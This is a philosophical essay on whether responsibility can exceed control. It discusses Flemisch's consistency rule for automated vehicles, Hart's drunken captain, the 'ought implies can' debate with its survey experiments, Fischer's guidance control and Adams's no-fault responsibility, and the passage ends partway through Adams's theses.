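# Can responsibility rightly exceed control? Role, prospective and strict responsibility, and the consistency rule

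## The consistency rule and the senses of responsibility

Responsibility is the relation between people and the things they must look after, answer for or put right. Everyday judgment ties it to control. Nobody blames a man for knocking a stranger over if the wind pushed him, but most people would if he did it on purpose. Aristotle already listed coercion and force of circumstances among the conditions that excuse a person from blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* describes a reading on which he thought people are not responsible for what they cannot control.

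Engineers who design vehicles that people and machines steer together use a rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. By this rule, a ship's captain seems to have too much responsibility. If the ship runs aground while he is asleep and an officer is in charge of the bridge, the captain still answers for it. He is a stock example of responsibility that comes with a position. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes the captain as responsible for everything that happens on the ship, as a parent is for a child's behaviour.

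### The rule

The fullest statement of this consistency rule comes from Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*. Their subject was highly automated cars, though they meant the rule for any system in which people and machines share control. They started from dictionary definitions and narrowed them:

- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out. It takes in competence and also resources, such as time, tools and personnel.
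- Authority is what an actor may and may not do. It has two levels. Control authority is permission to carry out a given share of the control, and change authority is permission to alter who has which share.
- Control is the power to influence a situation so that it develops, or stays, as the controller prefers. It usually takes a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting, and a driver who looks away from the road breaks the loop.
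- Responsibility covers three things in the dictionary: a moral obligation to behave correctly, a duty to deal with something, and being accountable or to blame for something. In a human–machine system, people assign it beforehand to motivate certain actions and evaluate it afterwards.

Ability makes control possible and authority makes it permissible, but someone who has both may still do nothing. Responsibility is supposed to motivate that person to act.

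The safety researchers Woods, Cook and Dekker had already tied responsibility to authority, and Flemisch and colleagues added ability to the chain. Take one person, and let *B* be the set of control tasks she is able to do, *A* the set she is allowed to do, and *R* the set for which she carries responsibility. The rule is then

*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*

She must be allowed to do every task she is responsible for, and able to do every task she is allowed to do. Flemisch and colleagues speak of "portions" of control because they picture control as a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, but the ordering is the same. The rule limits what a person can be responsible for, but it doesn't make her responsible for everything she is able and allowed to do. Flemisch and colleagues remark, however, that ability and authority together sometimes create a responsibility, as when a bystander could have helped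 someone in danger and did not.

### A driver and an automated car

Suppose a car can steer and brake by itself on a motorway while a driver sits behind the wheel. Her position on a few control tasks might look like this.

| Task | Able? | Allowed? | Responsible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane by hand in clear weather | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfies the rule |
| Brake for a load that falls from a lorry, too close for human reflexes; the car brakes and its makers answer for it | No | No | No | Satisfies the rule |
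| The same braking, but the driver answers for it | No | No | Yes | Responsibility exceeds authority and ability |
| Keep the lane while the software ignores the steering wheel | Yes | No | Yes | Responsibility exceeds authority |
| Override the car during the emergency braking | No | Yes | No | Authority exceeds ability |

The last row is close to a breach that Flemisch and colleagues knowingly accepted in their own design, because the law then required that a driver always be able to override the machine.

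A driver's abilities and a car's change from minute to minute, so a design can satisfy the rule at noon and break it in fog an hour later. HAVEit, the project co-funded by the European Union that supplied the paper's examples, dealt with this at handovers. When the car's sensors deteriorated, the most automated driving mode was no longer offered, so the car's authority shrank with its ability. When the car needed to hand control back, it first warned the driver. It gave up control only when she had clearly taken over, with her hands on the wheel and either pressure on the wheel or a pedal, or a button pushed for a lower level of automation. Responsibility moved to her together with control. If she did not react, the car brought itself to a safe stop and stayed there.

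Flemisch and colleagues also describe the extreme violation, in which a machine does the whole control task while the human keeps all the responsibility. This arrangement can still satisfy the nested sets. If the driver is alert, skilled and free to take the wheel whenever she likes, she may do and can do every task she answers for, even though the car has done all the driving. The arrangement violates a further clause in their full definition of consistency, under which more responsibility should go to whoever had more control, or to the people behind the machine if the machine had it. This clause concerns the control a person actually exercised, whereas the sets concern the control a person could have exercised. A sleeping captain's responsibility is much harder to reconcile with the clause than with the sets.

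How hard the captain is to reconcile with the sets depends on how broadly "ability" is read. Flemisch and colleagues count the people at an actor's disposal among his resources and say explicitly that his ability includes theirs. So a captain with a competent officer on the bridge is able, through that officer, to keep the ship off the rocks, and he has the authority to take the ship back. They give a similar example from aviation. A captain may take over from the co-pilot at any time, and when a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, people usually hold the captain responsible as well. They present this as a model of cooperation and nowhere call it a breach. But ability can't include everyone a person could ever call on, or the head of a large company would be able to do almost anything and the rule would hardly constrain her. Flemisch and colleagues also list time as a resource,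 which suggests a narrower reading in which help counts only if it can arrive before the harm does.

The rule also refers to responsibility twice, once when people assign it beforehand and again when they judge the result. In its most exact wording, it limits only the responsibility assigned beforehand, while the clause about who had more control concerns what happened. In practice, a court may divide responsibility into shares of 20 and 80 per cent after an accident, but Flemisch and colleagues observe that the division beforehand is seldom a crisp number. Commonly, the developers are responsible for a machine that behaves correctly by the standards of the day, and the operator is responsible for using it as the manual directs. An argument about whether responsibility may exceed control can easily shift from the duty assigned beforehand to the judgment afterwards, and engineers, unlike legal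 philosophers, have no separate words for the two.

### Hart's drunken captain

The Oxford philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish the senses of "responsibility" in his 1967 article "Varieties of Responsibility", reprinted the next year in *Punishment and Responsibility*. Talbert (2016), in *Moral Responsibility*, and Johnson, in *Responsibility*, both quote the story in full, with the same wording.

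In Hart's example, the captain, X, "was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew." On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else on it. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. He behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and his career showed that he was not a responsible person. He always said that the exceptional winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property, and he is "morally responsible for the deaths of many women and children."

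Hart drew four senses of responsibility from this story. The opening sentence uses *role responsibility*, which covers the duties a person has because of a place or office, such as captain or parent. X had this responsibility before he started drinking, and would have had it on a voyage where nothing went wrong. It also fits the rule least well, at least if Cane (2016) is right. In *Role Responsibility*, Cane argues that in public institutions it rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. If so, a minister's responsibilities could match her authority and still exceed what she is personally able to do.

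*Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever brought the result about, which can be a storm as well as a captain. In Talbert's version of the case, the ship would have survived either the storm or the captain's drunkenness alone. People can have causal responsibility without any control. In Johnson's example, a driver runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack, and she causes the accident but is not to blame for it. Some engineers use the term more narrowly. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a human working with a machine has causal responsibility for an outcome only if they have some control over it. That convention is sensible for measuring how much the human contributed, but it makes the disputed link between responsibility and control part of the definition, so Johnson's broader usage is better for testing that link.

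The courts found *liability responsibility*, which Johnson applies to the person or group that others expect to pay damages, make compensation or sometimes explain what happened. According to Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Hart ended up with a subtler account, in which being responsible means meeting a certain range of the conditions for liability, mostly psychological ones, on the assumption that the rest hold. Someone can therefore say "I am responsible for this" and leave open which consequences, if any, will follow. Johnson also defines strict liability as liability without wrongdoing and without a causal connection to the event. But her own example, a firm whose defective product injures someone despite every precaution, does seem to include a causal connection, and the liability is strict because the firm is not at fault.

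*Capacity responsibility* is what the doctors certified: the power to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate about it, and to act on the decision. This is a kind of control over oneself, not over a ship. Writers on machines often take this capacity for granted in people. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which adapts Hart's scheme to AI systems, leaves it out for that reason.

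Blameworthiness combines these senses of responsibility. In Johnson's account, a person is typically to blame when she had the capacity to understand and control her behaviour, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. Hart's captain meets all three conditions. A captain who is asleep in his cabin, having left a good officer on watch with sensible orders, seems to fail the second condition and perhaps the third, but he still answers for the ship.

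The phrase "answers for" reveals a gap in Hart's scheme. Gardner, taking up a complaint by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, thinks Hart was too preoccupied with blame and its consequences. People often ask who is responsible because they want that person to explain why something was done. Johnson groups explanation with damages and compensation, but a person can owe only an explanation. Answerability therefore needs its own category, alongside liability and blame.

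### Looking forward and looking back

These senses also differ in time. *Prospective* responsibility is a duty to ensure that something happens or does not happen. *Retrospective* responsibility concerns what has already happened. Role responsibility is the most common prospective kind, though people also take on tasks that are not part of any office. Causal responsibility, liability and blame for the wreck are all retrospective. When someone says that a country has a moral responsibility to help another, they mean that it has an obligation to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets that usage aside before turning to accountability for actions.

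Prospective and retrospective responsibility affect each other. The captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, so people hold him responsible for a shipwreck. The usual justification, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that he might have prevented it if he had taken his duty more seriously. The same article says it is wrong to hold someone fully responsible for actions she took under unrealistic and over-demanding responsibilities. This is probably the closest philosophical claim to the engineers' rule. But the article also describes a person who hires a car and may have to pay part of the repair costs after an accident that was not her fault, because she accepted that risk when she signed. Her duty to pay does not depend on whether she could have prevented the damage.

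Whether responsibility exceeds control therefore depends on what has to be controlled. Gardner mentions an insurer that must pay for storm damage to a house. The insurer cannot control the storm, but it is responsible only for paying, which it can control. Many other apparent cases of responsibility without control will turn out to be similar, though a captain's duty to keep passengers safe may not, since it is a duty to achieve that result.

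Whether someone had control can also depend on which moment one considers. Hart's captain was perhaps too drunk to save anyone when the storm struck, but he had been able to stay sober. His responsibility is derivative because it comes from an earlier choice that he did control, so it fits the rule if one looks at the whole voyage. Aristotle counted drunkenness as an excuse, but the encyclopedia notes that one may perhaps blame a person for getting drunk.

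Causal and capacity responsibility drop out of the dispute, since the first never required control and the second is itself a form of it. The remaining questions concern duties and verdicts. May a person rightly have a duty, through a role or otherwise, to secure a result that she does not yet have the ability or authority to secure? And may others rightly demand an explanation or payment from her, or blame her, for a result she was never able to prevent? The answers could differ for each of these, and they will also depend on whether "able to prevent" requires the power to bring about a different outcome (regulative control) or only that she acted from her own responsiveness to reasons (guidance control).

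## Whether "ought" implies "can", and what control responsibility needs

The consistency rule sounds like plain fairness, and a short argument would make it a requirement of morality. The argument has three premises:

1. To be responsible for an outcome is to have an obligation to bring it about.
2. A person has an obligation to do only what she can do.
3. A person can do only what she has the ability and authority to control.

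If all three are true, nobody's responsibility can exceed her control. Her set of responsibilities *R* lies within both her authority *A* and her ability *B*. The full rule also forbids authority without ability. Premises about obligation can't support that part, because a permission doesn't oblige anyone to use it. If a driver may override her car's emergency braking but could never react in time, her permission is useless, but it doesn't put an unfair duty on her. Engineers therefore need some other reason to keep authority within ability.

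Premise 1 fits only prospective responsibility. A firm that must pay for an injury is obligated only to pay, like Gardner's insurer after a storm. *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand 2023) treats liability as an obligation to put something right, and accountability as an obligation to account for it. If this is right, "ought implies can" requires only that the person can pay or explain now, whether or not she had any control over the accident.

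Even a prospective responsibility may not require success. Eva Kittay, who writes on the ethics of care, thinks that a carer who fails to help someone flourish hasn't fully cared for them, however hard she tried. But Kittay (2016), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?*, holds that the carer is obliged only to try as best she can. If every responsibility worked this way, people would need control only over their own efforts, and a captain could be responsible for his passengers' safety in a storm that no ship would survive. If his duty is to keep them safe, he needs the power to do so, and the other two premises apply in full.

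### A separate argument about blame

Some defenders of the rule have blame in mind, and that calls for a different argument. Thomas Nagel, in his work on moral luck, discussed how far moral judgment depends on things that nobody controls. Such judgments violate the *control principle*, which Dana Nelkin later gave its standard formulation. It holds that people are open to moral assessment only so far as what is being assessed depends on factors within their control. Martin Sand thinks this is too broad, because control matters little or not at all to some kinds of moral assessment. One can think a person callous, for instance, without supposing that she chose to be. Sand's version covers only blame: "People are blameworthy only for things within their control."

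Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, describes two drunk truck drivers who recklessly run a stop sign. Only one hits a pedestrian, because nobody happens to be crossing in front of the other. Both are at fault, unlike the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example, who kills a child through no fault of his own. Fischer concludes that the two drunk drivers are equally blameworthy, although only one is responsible for running someone over. On his view, luck affects what a person is to blame for, but not how much they are to blame. Anyone who blames the unlucky driver more severely has to reject the control principle.

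She can still believe that "ought" implies "can", because both drivers had the same obligation, to stay off the road after drinking, and both could have met it. So "ought implies can" doesn't entail the control principle. The control principle doesn't entail "ought implies can" either. Suppose a woman can't repay a loan on the day it is due because her bank has collapsed. Someone could think that she still ought to repay it that day, but that nobody may blame her for failing to. This person accepts the control principle and denies that "ought" implies "can".

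The two are easy to confuse because many people also assume that a person is blameworthy only for failing in an obligation. Given that assumption, "ought implies can" entails that nobody is to blame for omitting what she couldn't do at the time. But it still doesn't settle how much to blame the two truck drivers, who both failed in an obligation.

An engineer who appeals to fairness therefore has to defend both the limit on responsibility assigned beforehand, which depends on "ought implies can", and the clause about who had more control, which is closer to the control principle.

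### Debts and dilemmas

Premise 2 is the principle that "ought implies can". More exactly, if a person ought at a certain time to do something, then she can do it at that time. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) traces support for the principle back to Cicero and finds a more explicit statement in Kant.

A familiar kind of counterexample to the principle that "ought" implies "can" is a debtor who makes himself unable to pay. He owes a friend £1,000, due on Friday, but gambles it away on Thursday night and has no way of getting more by Friday. If the principle holds, he has no obligation on Friday to pay that day, and he seems to have escaped the obligation by behaving badly. Turri (2017), in *How “Ought” Exceeds but Implies “Can”*, lists related complaints. He thinks the principle conflicts with the logic of excuses and with some apologies, and that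 it threatens to trivialise many obligations. If someone's car breaks down and she apologises for missing a meeting, she seems to admit that she ought to have been there, and the breakdown only explains why she wasn't.

A defender can reply that the debtor's obligations changed over time. On Thursday he could still pay on time, so he had an obligation to do so, and this required him to keep the money safe. He broke that obligation when he gambled. On Friday he has new ones, such as telling his friend and paying as soon as he can. He is to blame and still owes the money. The friend loses only the right to say that the debtor ought to pay today, though most friends would think they could still say it.

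The woman whose bank collapsed is harder to deal with in this way, because she did nothing wrong on Thursday. The defender has to distinguish a debt from an obligation to act. Her creditor has a claim on whatever money she gets later, but she has no obligation to hand over today what she doesn't have.

The two debtor cases give little support for assigning responsibility without control, because both debtors were once able to pay. A driver whose employer orders her to catch failures too fast for human reflexes was never able to do so. A person can believe that a debtor's duty survives the loss of the ability to pay without believing that the driver ever had a duty to catch those failures.

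Moral dilemmas challenge the principle that "ought" implies "can" even when nobody has lost an ability. Suppose that a person ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, but can't do both. The principle of agglomeration implies that she ought to do *a* and *b* together. If "ought" implies "can", then she can do both, but she can't, so one of the two principles must be false. In *Moral Failure* (2015), Lisa Tessman rejects "ought implies can". She thinks that bad luck sometimes puts people in situations where they will fail morally whatever they do. Williams, whose work on moral conflict she draws on, kept "ought implies can" and rejected agglomeration. On his view, the person ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, but it doesn't follow that she ought to do both.

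Tessman discusses an episode from Primo Levi's life. After the Nazis abandoned Auschwitz, Levi, very weak himself, tried to help a prisoner from his home town in a ward full of men dying of dysentery. The others then begged him for help, and he couldn't help them all. Tessman thinks he had a responsibility to them that he could not meet. Kittay denies that he had this responsibility. As the child of two Holocaust survivors, she had felt responsible for her parents' suffering until a therapist asked how she could have saved them before she was born. She thinks Levi's pain was appropriate but that he did not fail morally.

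Kittay's comparison is a good reason not to treat feeling responsible as proof of being responsible. It doesn't refute Tessman, who thinks moral theory should do more than tell people how to act. Kittay answers that guiding action is moral theory's central role, and that anyone who agrees has no use for obligations they know nobody can carry out. Engineers should find Kittay's view more natural, since they assign responsibility beforehand to motivate people.

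Williams's solution also exposes a gap in the nested sets, which test tasks one at a time. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either of two drowning swimmers, but not both. She is able and allowed to save either one, so making her responsible for each rescue satisfies the rule, even though she can't carry out both. To catch this kind of overload, a designer has to check combinations of tasks that may fall due at the same time.

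### Whether "ought" only suggests "can"

Some philosophers accept that saying someone ought to do something usually suggests that he can, but deny that "ought" entails "can". Turri credits Walter Sinnott-Armstrong with the first authoritative statement of this kind of proposal, in 1984. A woman who says "I ate some of the biscuits" suggests that she left a few, but she can add "in fact, all of them" without contradicting herself. Philosophers of language call such a suggestion a *conversational implicature*. Similarly, telling a courier that he ought to deliver a package by four usually suggests that he can, since there would otherwise be little point in telling him. But the speaker can cancel the suggestion by saying "You ought to be there by four, and now you can't be."

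Turri explains the pattern by proposing that people use "ought" both to describe a responsibility and to encourage someone to fulfil it. In his view, a responsibility can outlast the ability to fulfil it, but encouraging someone to do the impossible isn't worthwhile.

Among the defenders, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, reply that people understand obligations as constraints on what they do. They argue that it would be rather incoherent to think such a constraint still applies when it can't have any effect. They concede that someone who deliberately makes himself unable to meet an obligation may be an exception. Streumer has also offered several arguments for the principle, but Henne, Semler and colleagues (2019), in *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, argue that his arguments fail.

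### Experiments on ordinary judgment

If "ought" entails "can", no one who understands both words should say that a person ought to do something while denying that the person can do it, but if "ought" only suggests "can", speakers will sometimes say this. Psychologists and philosophers have used short stories to test which view is right.

Buckwalter and Turri ran eight experiments with American residents recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but was unable to go because of either a serious car accident or clinical depression. The participants then picked one of four statements, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". When the obstacle was the car accident, 80 per cent chose "obligated" but "not physically able". When it was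 depression, 88 per cent chose the matching answer, though only 32 per cent agreed that Walter was literally unable to go.

Buckwalter and Turri then changed the story in ways that should have removed the obligation if it required ability. In one version, a man whose legs have been paralysed since birth sees a girl drowning, and 95 per cent of participants said that he ought to save her but was unable to. The figure was the same when no human could have swum fast enough. Participants also distinguished moral from legal obligation. When the man was suddenly paralysed, 78 per cent thought he was morally obligated but unable, while 74 per cent thought he had no legal obligation.

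Judgements of blame closely followed judgements of ability. In the last experiment, 79 people read about Walter's car accident and were asked about either obligation or blame. Of those asked about obligation, 85 per cent said that Walter was obligated but unable. Of those asked about blame, 97 per cent said that he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common-sense morality rejects "ought implies can", and suggested more cautiously that it might accept "blame implies can". One may likewise think that the woman whose bank collapsed was obligated though unable, and not blameworthy.

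Kurthy and colleagues thought the wording had produced the answers about obligation. Walter's story contains an obligation and then an inability, so "obligated, but not able" is the best summary of it, whatever the reader thinks happened to the obligation after the accident. They gave the story to 123 people. With the original wording, 88 per cent chose the "obligated" answer. When the choice was between "obligated, even if he is not able" and "not obligated, because he is not able", 5 per cent did. Just putting the inability first in each sentence lowered the figure from 88 to 47.5 per cent.

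They also asked 43 other people what they had meant by their answers. Of the 31 who accepted that Walter was literally unable to go and had chosen "obligated, but not able", 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident.

Kurthy and colleagues then repeated four of the stories with clearer questions that included the word "still" and the phrase "under these circumstances". The results for sudden physical inability were very different from the original results.

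| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: obligation despite inability | Kurthy and colleagues: still obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Walter, after a car accident, can't collect Brown | 80% | 1 person of 127 |
| A paralysed playground worker can't remove broken glass | 88–98% | 14% |
| A lifeguard can't reach both swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A paralysed passer-by can't save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

The words "even if" and "because" can't explain the difference by themselves. Kurthy and colleagues left them out of the playground story for about half of the participants, and 84 per cent of that group still said the worker had no obligation, compared with 88 per cent of those who read the story with the words included.

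Many of the minority who chose "still obligated" explained that the person should at least try, which is compatible with "ought implies can". Others wrote answers such as "That's his job." Kurthy and colleagues suspect that these participants were describing what the job normally demands, not what this worker had to do while paralysed, but they acknowledge that some may really believe that the duties of a role persist when nobody can carry them out.

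In 2017 Turri used a task that was less open to the objection about timing. He asked 118 people to draw bars on a timeline from 1pm to 5pm to show when Alex was able to deliver a document, when he was responsible for delivering it, and when it was worthwhile to encourage him. Alex had promised to deliver it by 4pm and, in one version, had to start driving by 3pm to do so. In that version, on average, the bar for ability ended at about 3:16, the bar for encouragement at 3:17, and the bar for responsibility at about 4:09. When Alex could email the document right up to the deadline, the bars for responsibility and encouragement both ended at about 4pm.

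In another experiment, Turri had 120 people judge what Alex's sister was doing when she told him that he ought to deliver a package on time. On a scale from 1 to 7, they agreed about equally that she was describing a moral obligation when the delivery was barely possible (4.88) and when it was no longer possible (5.08). Their agreement that she was encouraging him fell from 5.83 to 4.33, which is still slightly above the midpoint. In a last experiment, with 202 people, Turri varied whether the sister spoke to Alex or about him, and whether she spoke of today or yesterday. Participants took her to be describing an obligation in all four versions, but to be encouraging him only when she spoke to him about today.

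Turri calls his timelines a conclusive reply to Kurthy and colleagues. They answer the charge that participants had mixed up two moments in the story, but Kurthy and colleagues had also asked about the time after Walter's accident, and almost nobody thought he was still obligated then. Fault may explain why participants judged Walter differently from Alex. Walter was in hospital, whereas Alex had a car and an hour's drive ahead of him and didn't set off. A study by Chituc and colleagues, which Kurthy and colleagues report, fits this explanation. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, decides he would rather not, and stays at home until it is too late to get there. In this case, 60 per cent of participants gave answers on the side of the scale that implied he still ought to meet Brown at noon. When someone lost the ability through little or no fault of their own, most participants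 said the obligation lapsed. Kurthy and colleagues warn that people may have misread the odd story about Adams, but his case is the experimental counterpart of the gambling debtor's.

These surveys are relevant to the claim that the principle is an analytic truth, one that holds because of what the words mean. In *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, van Inwagen observes that many and perhaps most philosophers accept this claim. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) reason that the claim is false if competent speakers say someone ought to do what they know he can't. An entailment allows no exceptions, so a clear and repeatable answer about Adams would count for more than any number of answers about Walter that fit the principle. Semler and Henne (2019) review the evidence in *Recent experimental work on “ought” implies “can”* and think it counts against an entailment. Swapping "but" for "even if" changed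 the results, which is a reason to be less sure about any single one, and almost all the participants were Americans paid less than two dollars for a few minutes' work.

Surveys can't settle whether the principle is true as a claim about morality, because most people might believe that duties outlast abilities and be mistaken. Van Inwagen treats whether the survey results bear on the principle's truth as a separate question. Turri's distinction is still useful to designers. If urging someone to do the impossible is pointless, designers have no reason to assign an impossible duty, even if such duties exist.

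### Authority, and three strengths of "can"

Premise 3 combines ability with authority, but "ought implies can" concerns only ability. A nurse who has the right drug in her hand and knows how to give it can do so in the ordinary sense, even if she doesn't have permission. Limiting her responsibilities to what she has authority to do requires another principle, that nobody ought to do what they are not permitted to do. This is reasonable within a single set of rules, since a hospital that both orders her to give the drug and forbids it contradicts itself. But moral obligations can extend beyond an employer's permissions. If the only doctor collapses and the patient has minutes to live, perhaps the nurse ought to give the drug without permission.

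A person may be able to ensure an outcome or only to influence it, and may have been able to prevent it earlier but not now. Van de Poel and Sand point out that ensuring an outcome takes a strong capacity, the ability to bring it about under all possible external conditions. No captain can ensure a safe passage in this sense, and no parent can ensure that a child grows up honest. If "can" in premise 3 meant "can ensure", the argument would rule out most of the responsibilities people have.

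If any influence were enough, the argument would limit very little. A passenger who notices a light ahead could influence the ship's safety by shouting to the crew, but this hardly makes it fair to put her in charge of it. Engineers define control as the power to influence a situation so that it develops as one prefers, which lies somewhere between having any influence and ensuring the outcome. This definition suits a captain best if the power must also work in the conditions he can expect to meet. Van de Poel and Sand also look for a condition weaker than ensuring when they discuss future outcomes.

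### Control without alternatives

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In Fischer's version of Frankfurt's case, scientists have secretly put a device in Jones's brain that can detect what he is about to choose and change it. Jones sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks briefly, dives in and saves her. If he had been inclined to leave her, the scientists would have used the device to make him choose to save her, but they didn't need to. Jones deserves praise even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because the device had no part in what he did.

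Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses a car to separate two kinds of control. A driver turns right in the normal way. Unknown to him, the steering is broken so that the car would have gone right in exactly the same manner if he had tried to turn any other way. He guides the car, so he has *guidance control*, but he lacks *regulative control*, the power to make it go elsewhere. Fischer adds that a driving instructor with dual controls, ready to force the car to the right, could replace the broken steering in this example. Software that can override a driver creates a similar arrangement. If Fischer is right, the mere presence of the override doesn't excuse or discredit a driver who never triggers it.

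Guidance control of an action requires that the action come from the person's own mechanism, roughly the process of deliberation that led to it, and that this mechanism be *moderately reasons-responsive*. To test this, we keep the mechanism and the laws of nature fixed and ask what the person would do in other circumstances. She must show a coherent pattern of recognising reasons, and in at least one possible situation she must have a reason to act differently and do so for that reason. Fischer doesn't require that she always follow the best reason, because that would excuse everyone with a weak will. When we test Jones, we leave out the scientists' device because it didn't produce his choice.

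Fischer had more trouble with omissions. In another of his stories, Jones can't be bothered to save a drowning child, and she dies. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. In 1986 Fischer thought Jones was responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save her, because he couldn't have done so. He inferred that responsibility for an omission requires the ability to perform the omitted action, while responsibility for an action doesn't require the ability to avoid it.

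Alison McIntyre's forest ranger is a problem for that view. The ranger ought to light a backfire to stop a forest fire, and he has petrol and dry matches, but he decides not to out of laziness. A neurologist is monitoring his brain and would have stopped him from deciding to light it. The ranger couldn't have stopped the fire, yet he still seems responsible for letting it burn. If there is no neurologist but the fuel tank is empty and the matches are wet, McIntyre and Fischer agree that he isn't responsible for failing to stop it. By 1997 Fischer had given up the asymmetry. He now requires guidance control for both actions and omissions, and explains the difference between the cases by whether the outcome was sensitive to what the person did with his body. Wet matches and sharks make the outcome insensitive, but a neurologist who never intervenes doesn't.

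The ranger case bears on "ought implies can" as well as on blame. With the neurologist watching, the ranger couldn't light the backfire, so on a strict reading of "can" he had no obligation to light it, and it is hard to explain what he did wrong. McIntyre remarks that he could have lit it if he had decided to and had tried. If "can" requires only that, the ranger had an obligation and broke it. The consistency rule fits this reading well, because engineers count skill, time, tools and help as ability, but not the willingness to use them.

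### Outcomes and the poisoned lake

Control over an outcome in the world requires two links, which Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in their 1998 book and van de Poel and Sand also explain. First, the person's movement has to come from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. Second, the outcome has to depend in the right way on her movement. To check the second link, one keeps the actual kind of process, removes any event that would have triggered the outcome but didn't happen, and asks whether a different movement would have led to a different result.

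Suppose a woman shoots the mayor while a second gunman waits in case she fails. The mayor would have died whatever she did, so she had no regulative control over his death. But the test for guidance control leaves out the second gunman's shot, because it never happened. Without that shot, the mayor would have lived if she had not fired. She therefore had guidance control over his death and is open to blame for it.

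The test gives a strange result in a case by Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour the same amount of a substance into a lake, and two such amounts are enough to poison it. If one of them had poured nothing, the lake would still have been poisoned, since the test holds fixed what the other two actually did. The same is true of each of them, so by this test none of the three had guidance control over the poisoning, and none is to blame for it.

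Van de Poel and Sand think that all three are equally responsible. They suggest a weaker test, which requires only that the person's action make a difference to the outcome in at least one possible scenario. If only Anna and Ben had poured, each of them would have made the difference, and the same is true of every other pair. They admit that this test may be too weak, and it probably is unless one limits the scenarios. Turning on a lamp makes a difference to whether a bridge collapses if someone has wired the lamp to a bomb, but people who turn on ordinary lamps don't control bridges. Fischer had said in 1997 that he was leaving aside cases in which several causes are each enough at once.

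The consistency rule runs into the same difficulty over who was responsible for keeping the lake clean. None of the three could have kept it clean alone, so under the rule it seems that none of them was responsible. But each was able to pour nothing and could have had a duty to do so. The rule allows a duty about one's own contribution even where it rules out a duty about the total pollution. Whether this is enough depends on whether anyone else, such as a water authority, has the power to prevent that total.

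### Control at an earlier time

Hart's drunken captain was responsible derivatively, through his earlier choice to drink. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls the search for such an earlier moment tracing. In one of its examples, a pilot starts her take-off without releasing the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. She doesn't know it is still on, but she is to blame for the take-off if she is to blame for not knowing.

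Tracing fits the control principle well but gives less support to premise 2. The captain's earlier ability doesn't enable him to save the ship now. So if "ought" implies "can", his duty to save it lapsed when he became too drunk to do so, and the duty he broke was to stay sober.

Tracing may also justify blaming fewer people than it seems to. Neil Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that blame must trace back to an act that the person consciously believed was wrong when doing it. If the pilot skipped a check because she forgot it, and forgot it because she was tired, one has to find something earlier that she did knowing she shouldn't. Levy and Zimmerman think that such acts are rare, and Rosen thinks that they are very hard to identify. On this view, most ordinary blame for careless accidents is mistaken.

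Other philosophers require less, and some would blame a woman for drinking a third gin if she believes that getting drunk is wrong, even if she isn't thinking of that as she drinks. By their standard, a driver who stayed up all night before a long journey and fell asleep shortly before her car signalled her to take over could be to blame for not taking over, if she knew better. But tracing can't make her blameworthy for missing a warning that came too late for any rested driver to act on, unless an earlier choice of hers, such as turning off the alarm, caused the delay.

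## Role responsibility and the ship's captain

People expect a ship's captain to bring the ship and everyone on it safely into port, and if the ship sinks, they don't think a good attempt fulfils that duty. Role responsibility in this sense means being in charge of an outcome because of one's position. The position usually leaves open which actions will produce the outcome. A porter who must lock six doors at ten o'clock has a list of tasks, whereas a captain decides for himself whether to change course, slow down, wait for better weather or wake the engineer.

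The American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams defends the view that people can be responsible for more than their efforts. Limiting responsibility to effort can seem fairer, because outcomes also depend on luck.

### Responsibility for outcomes without fault

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, limits his defence to bad outcomes for which the responsible person is not at fault. He sets aside whether anyone deserves blame or punishment for them. He asks how a person should conduct herself in view of her relation to an outcome, and leaves aside how other people should treat her. He gives no definition and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions, because he thinks that responsibility for outcomes is a family of social relations with different causal patterns. His four theses are:

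1. A person can be responsible for a bad outcome without fault, chiefly because taking a risk is often the right thing to do, and sometimes unavoidable, even when it would be wrong to bring about the bad result on purpose.
2. People can share the ownership of risks and the responsibility for outcomes. They often do, and in many cases they ought to recognise that many people share it.
3. When someone owes repair for an outcome that was not her fault, the repair typically extends a responsibility she already had to bring about good outcomes and prevent bad ones in the same area.
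4. Responsibility for outcomes binds people morally largely because they count on each other for outcomes, and need to.

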